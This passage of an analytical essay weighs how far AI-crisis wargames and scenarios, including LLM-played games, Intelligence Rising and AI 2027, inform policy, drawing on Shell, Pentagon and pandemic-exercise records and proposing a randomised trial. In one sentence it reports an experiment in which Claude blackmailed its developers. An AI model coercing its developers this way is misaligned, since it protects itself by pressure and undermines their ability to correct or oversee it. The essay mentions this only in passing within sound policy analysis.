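Matlin lists five kinds of failure. "Decision laundering" presumably means that a choice gains authority because a game seems to have produced it. "Adjudication opacity" means that nobody can explain a ruling, and the attachés who faced the simulated Russia complained about something close to it. "Role collapse" fits the pacifists and sociopaths who behaved alike. "Escalation-through-adjudication" is escalation that comes from the referee, whose role most of the experiments on escalation have not examined separately. The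 fifth is a "failure of strategic imagination".

The demand is reasonable for games that feed directly into policy, but human games don't meet it either. No facilitator of Intelligence Rising has an auditable argument for each ruling. A proportionate version might require more evidence for more consequential uses. If a game is used to suggest questions for a human exercise, a complete log might be enough. If it is used to claim that one policy works better than another, the designers should also show that the ranking holds when the model, referee or wording changes. They should repeat those checks for each new model. Agreement with experts fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so results for an old model don't carry over to its successor, and the models in use by late 2026 are far more capable than any that Lamparth and colleagues tested.

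### Whether thousands of runs reveal new futures

Model players appeal to anyone worried about sudden change mainly because they make games easy to repeat. CSIS argues that human games are often stuck with one bad starting scenario, and that if China begins fully mobilised and the United States out of position, the same side wins every time. A model can write hundreds of different openings in an afternoon, so designers should at least be able to test more than their favourite.

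More runs help to find types of future that a model rarely produces. If one has a 0.3% chance of appearing in each run, a thousand runs have a 95% chance of producing it at least once, while ten runs have only a 3% chance. But more runs don't help if the model has no chance of producing that type of future. Suppose a model has ten basic stories about an AI crisis and is equally likely to produce each one. On average, it would take 29 runs to see all ten, and the other 971 of a thousand runs would repeat them with different names and dates.

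Instructing the referee to include unexpected consequences doesn't remove this limit, because the events may surprise the players but are still ones the model readily generates. Recent models were probably also trained on *AI 2027* and commentaries on it, so the AI crises they generate may resemble the published ones. If model weights are stolen in most of the runs, a planner could easily mistake the influence of one well-known story for independent confirmation of it.

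A Defense One essay (2025) sorts uses of AI in wargames by whether the topic is well understood and whether the game system is new. For a familiar topic, designers can check the model's answers against what they know. The risk is greatest when they build an entirely new system to explore a poorly understood problem, as in a simulated take-off with models as the players and referee.

Researchers could measure novelty by giving the same opening to a thousand model runs and to thirty groups of people. They could remove the names and style from the results, ask judges who don't know the source to sort them into distinct kinds of future, and count how many new kinds each further run or group adds. If the model runs add almost no new kinds after the first fifty while the human groups are still adding them, the money should go to people. Mixing several companies' models might produce more kinds,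 but fewer than expected if the models were trained on much the same text.

Researchers could run a harder test using past events. The small model in the early Snow Globe trials had no training data from after 2022, so it had no record of the reasoning models of 2024 or the AI accelerations of 2026. Researchers could have models of that age write thousands of histories of the following four years and count how many include a sudden gain from letting systems reason at length before answering. Kokotajlo imagined something like this in a single story in 2021. Old models write and plan poorly, so a failure would not show that newer models would fail too, but a success would be the first good evidence that cheap runs can anticipate a sudden change that most forecasters missed.

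## What is known about the value to policymakers

Evidence that an exercise helps policymakers can show, from weakest to strongest, that officials read the scenario or played the game, found it useful, changed their beliefs, changed a decision, or got a better outcome than they would have had without it. Each is harder to show than the one before. Organisers mostly report the first two, because they can count participants and hand out a questionnaire, but officials can rate an exercise highly without changing any decision.

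| Case | Strongest evidence so far | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science's AI scenarios | Found useful: departments use them and ask for them | GO-Science |
| Intelligence Rising | Changed beliefs, as an impression | The game's facilitators |
| *AI 2027* | Reached the US vice-president | The vice-president |
| RAND's AI exercises | Reached officials | RAND |
| Pentagon wargames | Informed decisions on forces and space policy | The armed services |
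| Shell's oil scenarios | Changed investment decisions; a better outcome is disputed | Shell's planners |
| Exercise Cygnus, a British flu exercise | Changed some decisions | Auditors and a public inquiry |
| Crimson Contagion, an American flu exercise | Changed one decision, on flu vaccines | The White House |

In most rows, the people reporting the benefit ran the exercise or had a reason to defend it. None of the AI cases includes a reported change in a decision.

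### The record for AI

British departments have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and the scenarios are "in regular demand", according to the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). The office offers departments help in applying them, so it is well placed to know. But its foreword and introduction don't mention any policy that a department adopted, dropped or rewrote as a result. The most specific evidence is that the health department adapted the scenarios for its own use, so officials there thought them worth some effort, but it is unknown whether a health plan then changed. GO-Science could fill much of this gap by asking each department which decision changed and what it would otherwise have been. Even if the answers were confidential, it could publish the number of departments that reported a changed decision.

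Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which had come out only weeks earlier. When Douthat asked about pausing AI development, Vance worried that China would carry on, a common view in Washington long before the story appeared. The interview is good evidence that the story reached him, but there seems to be no public evidence that it changed anything he did.

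A month later, members of the House committee on competition with China asked witnesses about automated AI research and loss of control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* says this level of awareness would have been unthinkable months earlier. Both subjects are central to *AI 2027*, but Transformer does not mention the story, and the members could have drawn on other sources. One member brought up an experiment in which Claude had blackmailed its developers. Some members may have learned of the story second-hand from advocacy groups, an influence that might be impossible to trace. Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, for example, used the story to argue that the United States must address AI's risks today.

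More than 250 people have played Intelligence Rising, including some from governments, according to a Google DeepMind essay republished by The Living Library. It is unclear how many were officials. The facilitators' own list of 43 games identifies no client as a government body, although it labels three only as "other". The facilitators believe that players came to see transformative AI as possible and became humbler about their own plans. CSER surveys players before and after the game, which could properly test that belief, and promised to publish the results "shortly". No participant evaluation from Lara Mani and colleagues at CSER seems to have appeared, so the claim that the game changes minds still rests on the impressions of people who designed it.

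RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* names no decision that anyone changed after playing its crisis exercises. Some effects may be secret, and others may not have had time to appear. Researchers could compare the capabilities that players asked for with what their agencies later paid for. A match would be weak evidence that the exercises influenced spending, because agencies were buying AI expertise anyway. A budget document that cited an exercise would be much stronger evidence.

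*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* is one of two small studies that measured beliefs directly. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts spent three hours considering the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. They also saw data on 35 earlier American innovations. Their average estimate was 34%, and their first estimates closely predicted their final ones, with an R² of 0.9. R² can miss a change that everyone shares. If all eleven people had raised their estimates by ten points, it would have been 1. Still, the researchers concluded that discussion had mostly not changed people's minds. This is useful to officials because it suggests that more discussion would not have settled the question, and that they should prepare for both private and government-led development.

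The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed a different audience. It asked 89 people the same questions before and after a Harvard event about a book warning of human extinction. This design can detect a change in views on the day, but the audience chose to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. An evaluation of an AI scenario that copied this design would have the same weaknesses.

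### What the Pentagon can and cannot trace

The US military has far more experience of turning games into policy, but its officials told GAO that it is difficult to link any one wargame to a specific policy outcome, because games should run in series and alongside live exercises, computer models and other experiments. They also said that no single game should justify a major decision. That is sensible advice, but when a decision draws on many sources, it is hard to tell whether a particular game was worth the money.

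The armed services credit wargames with influencing decisions. The Marine Corps says wargames, exercises and experiments support its ten-year plan to cut some kinds of unit and reorganise others. The Space Force says a series of wargames begun in 2001 influenced the National Space Policy and the creation of joint centres for space operations. According to War on the Rocks, Pentagon teams wargamed candidates for the 2018 National Defense Strategy. These claims extend to the fourth step, a changed or at least better-informed decision. The fifth step cannot be assessed yet, because no major war has tested the decisions.

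The war in the Pacific tested the Naval War College's war games. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that the games had prepared the Navy for everything that happened there except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz was a grateful former student, and his recollection probably flatters the games. The exception still matters, because the games had covered the enemy's ships, bases and likely routes but not suicide attacks by its pilots.

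GAO identified ten sets of guidance on wargame quality in use across the Pentagon, with 13 principles in common, so the profession largely agrees on what good practice is, but applying it is harder. The Joint Staff had no regular system for grading outside providers. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as space, lacked the resources they needed for wargaming. Command officials said that without dedicated staff they could not run games quickly when events changed. Outside research centres could fill in, but sometimes took a long time to write their reports. With AI scenarios, a developer may have already replaced the model involved in the crisis by the time a slow report comes out.

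Wargame results also spread poorly. The Pentagon has a central repository of wargames, but most organisations don't have to contribute to it, and several officials did not know that it existed. Joint Staff managers are more favourable in an article for the Modern War Institute. They report that 73% of views came from organisations that had not run the game in question, though a view is evidence only that the material reached someone. They also send a monthly summary to more than 500 officials. Both accounts can be true, since the people who open the repository may be looking for other people's work while many of their colleagues never open it.

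The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations and has carried out three, all about training and qualifications for wargamers. The recommendations to share results and to assess the use of outside providers were still open in December 2025. Without shared results, nobody can compare many games on the same subject to see which findings recur. Governments and laboratories that keep their AI exercises private will have the same problem.

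### Shell and the oil shock

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team in London in the early 1970s, described its oil scenarios in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. Managers did nothing with the team's first scenarios, which restated uncertainties they already knew about. The team then studied what the oil-producing governments wanted. Some of these governments earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. In 1972 the team told Shell's directors that oil could stay cheap and plentiful only if several unlikely things, which Wack called miracles, happened together.

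The team expected a price shock by about 1975, when an agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The shock came in October 1973 with an Arab-Israeli war and an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The scenario had the wrong trigger and too late a date, but it correctly identified the mechanism, which was that producers would gain by selling less.

Shell's planners reported that its refining managers moved money from new capacity into equipment that makes more valuable products from each barrel. Competitors kept adding capacity for several years, although demand was no longer growing as they had expected. If the planners' account is right, the scenarios changed a decision, and probably made it more profitable. But Wack admitted that only about a third of the company's main decision centres had really acted on the scenarios before the crisis. Even a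 vivid presentation to the directors did not reach most of the people who approved investments.

The claim that scenarios made Shell more successful than its rivals is much weaker. It comes mainly from the planners, and we can't observe how Shell would have done without scenarios. The company's fortunes also depended on which oil fields it owned and which ones governments nationalised. Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, disputed parts of the familiar story in a 2012 article about the company in the 1970s. And in 1973 Shell bought into Gulf Oil's nuclear-reactor business, which lost a great deal of money. Nuclear power looks more attractive when oil is expected to be expensive, so correctly expecting high oil prices may have made a bad investment easier to approve.

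### Two rehearsals for the wrong virus

Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's response to pandemic influenza over three days in October 2016. More than 900 people took part, from ministers to local emergency planners. In the scenario, the country was seven weeks into an outbreak that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Local responders, for example, doubted that social care could look after the patients hospitals would need to discharge.

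In response, officials drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, which became a starting point for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. But the National Audit Office found that by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons. The government had moved many of the staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. It did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it, so for almost four years outsiders could not ask what had happened to the other lessons.

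Crimson Contagion, a series of American exercises in 2019, ended about five months before the country confirmed its first case of Covid-19. In the scenario, a new influenza virus arrived from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. According to the draft report, which the *New York Times* described in March 2020, federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states received confusing guidance on closing schools, and the country could not make enough protective equipment. All three problems recurred in the real pandemic. The White House defended its record by citing an executive order on improving flu vaccines that it had issued after the exercise.

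With that order, the government acted on the part of the exercise that depended most on the particular virus its designers had chosen, since better flu vaccines help mainly against flu. The problems the exercise found, unclear authority and a shortage of masks, would cripple the response to almost any respiratory virus.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its first report in July 2024, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The main national strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The Inquiry found that officials had paid too little attention to preventing infections through mass testing, contact tracing and isolation. The assumption was reasonable for a fast-moving flu, but officials had not considered what they would do about a virus whose spread could be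 stopped.

In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British health officials ran a smaller exercise, called Alice, about an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes MERS. It raised the need for a plan on quarantine and self-isolation. Officials had therefore imagined something close to Covid-19, but the flu plan remained the main plan. Another scenario would not have helped unless someone had the authority to rewrite the main plan when the scenario conflicted with it.

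#### Planning for a break of another kind

Shell's scenario stayed useful even though events differed from its story, because the company's response depended on producers restricting supply and hardly at all on why or when they did it. Britain's flu strategy failed because an important part of it depended on how one kind of virus spreads. In assumption-based planning, this is called a load-bearing assumption. Planners can look for such assumptions by changing the cause of the crisis in the scenario and marking every part of the plan that no longer works.

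Suppose a government rehearses the theft of an AI model from a leading American laboratory, and the exercise produces a list of security contacts at five companies and a team that can test any model within three days. If the next dangerous system comes from an open-weight developer abroad, the contact list is nearly useless, but the testing team is as valuable as before. If the government can fund only one, the choice depends on how sure it is about the source of the next crisis. To use invented figures, suppose the list prevents 60% of the damage in the rehearsed crisis and 5% in any other, while the team prevents 30% in both. The list is then better only if the chance that the next crisis is the rehearsed one is above about 45% (25 ÷ 55).

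A goal of general preparation, such as "improve resilience", is so vague that a department can always claim to have met it. The best remedy is to use one specific scenario to define what the preparation must achieve, and a second scenario with a different cause to check whether it does. For example, a minister who paid for faster model testing because of a theft scenario should also see it used in a scenario about an accident.

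### Harms, and what defenders say

An exercise can leave officials more certain than they should be. Axios opened its article on Intelligence Rising by reporting that the project "validates" growing alarm about an AI race. The designers made companies race by default, so the game can only illustrate that alarm. Guidance from the US Joint Chiefs, quoted by GAO, uses equally strong language, describing multiple wargames and experiments as providing "objective substantiation" and an evidential basis for investment decisions.

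Confidence can also rise without much learning. *Evaluation Academy* (2025), from the British government's Evaluation Task Force, tested a course that trains analysts to teach policy evaluation to their colleagues. Attendees gained about one point on a five-point confidence scale compared with a control group, but their lead on a knowledge test was not statistically significant. The course did not fail, since it was meant to build confidence and most attendees already knew the subject. But the result suggests that asking players in a crisis exercise whether they feel better prepared may not show how much they learned.

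Professional wargamers largely accept this criticism. Gordon (2023), in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, quotes Becca Wasser, who ran the gaming laboratory at the Center for a New American Security. She warned against relying on games alone to promote a concept or capability, and recommended always pairing their results with other research. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising would add that their players often leave less sure of themselves after rivals have wrecked their plans. A player could plausibly become humbler about strategy but too sure that a real crisis will look like the one in the game.

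The flu exercises show how rehearsing one scenario can draw attention away from others. Influenza was a sensible choice because it had caused several pandemics and would cause more, but it was rehearsed on a large scale while exercises on other diseases remained small. Defenders can fairly reply that officials remember a story and ignore a list of forty risks, and that nobody can rehearse everything. Organisers could at least measure this effect by asking participants to list the AI crises that worry them before the exercise and again a month later. If the second list is shorter, or if most of it now resembles the exercise, the organisers should run a different exercise next.

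Sponsors can influence conclusions too. Officials at one combatant command told GAO about a wargame run by an aerospace contractor and wondered whether the company was using it to recommend systems it sold. A contractor may also want to please the sponsor to win the next contract. Government staff have less reason to sell anything, but may avoid results that embarrass their superiors. The Naval War College reduces this pressure by keeping its wargamers outside the sponsor's chain of command, and federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity.

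Philanthropic funding removes the sales motive. RAND pays for its work on artificial general intelligence from operating income and gifts, and it gives donors no influence over findings or recommendations. This policy protects the findings better than it protects the choice of topic. A donor who pays for exercises on AI catastrophe helps decide what senior officials spend time on, even if every report is independent. A government also influences which questions are studied when it commissions only exercises in which its existing strategy can succeed.

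The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, prompt publication of the findings, and regular use of red teams from outside government to challenge plans. The Marine Corps similarly plans to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days. Publication would let readers see who paid for an exercise, what its designers assumed and whether anyone acted on the result, though it would not remove a sponsor's bias.

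The most practical defence of these methods is that few alternatives exist, an argument War on the Rocks makes for wargames. For most officials, though, the alternative is an ordinary briefing, which is cheaper and takes less time. A trial could test whether a scenario or game does better than a good briefing.

### A trial that governments could run

Governments and researchers have already done most of the difficult parts of a randomised trial of AI exercises, though separately. The Evaluation Task Force recruited 118 civil servants, randomly gave 63 of them a place on its July 2025 course, and put the other 55 on a waiting list for November. It randomised within each department so that both groups would have a similar mix of departments, and it published its analysis plan beforehand. ICF's *Helping the UK Civil Service with impact and evaluation insights* describes another randomised trial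 of training, with more than 150 civil servants, of whom 73% answered the follow-up survey. Lamparth and colleagues showed that people with government and military experience will join a randomised wargame.

1. Departments nominate policy teams whose work depends on AI. Organisers randomly choose half of the teams in each department for the exercise. The others receive a briefing of the same length, with the same facts, and a place in the exercise 18 months later.
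2. Before the draw, each team records a real decision that it expects to make, its preferred option and its reasons. Team members also give 90% ranges for several measures of AI progress and list the crises that they think most likely.
3. A week after the session, and again after three months, the teams update these records. Judges who don't know which teams took part compare the decisions, including what each team actually spent, bought or drafted.
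4. After a real surprise, an independent panel collects the same evidence from every team: how long it took to produce options for ministers, whether its existing plan applied, and what it had to improvise.

The panel should define a surprise in advance, perhaps as an AI result outside most teams' 90% ranges or an incident that forces ministers to meet. Its members should not know the earlier results, or they might choose an event that suits those results. The control teams need a long wait for training because they must still be untrained when the surprise comes. If qualifying surprises arrive at random, about once a year, the chance of at least one within 18 months is 78%. In the four months between the July and November courses, it would be 28%.

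The main difficulty in running a trial is recruiting enough officials. With 118 officials answering individually, a trial could reliably detect an increase from 30% to about 55% in the share who choose a particular option, such as starting to train AI inspectors now. Detecting an increase from 30% to 45% would take about 320 officials, and organisers would need to recruit about 440 if only 73% answered the follow-up. Members of the same team also tend to think alike. With teams of five and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates' answers, the number to recruit rises to about 610. One department could not supply that many, but several governments using the same materials could, as could one government over several rounds.

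A changed decision is only the fourth step. To reach the fifth, the judges would have to compare what the teams did after the surprise. However many teams take part, one surprise provides only one test of how well the training carries over. If the exercise and the surprise both involved model theft, trained teams might do better simply because they had already rehearsed a theft. Organisers could give half of the trained teams a different scenario, such as an accident in a power grid. If both trained groups then outperformed the briefed teams, the trained teams would have learned something that did not depend on the organisers guessing the right crisis.
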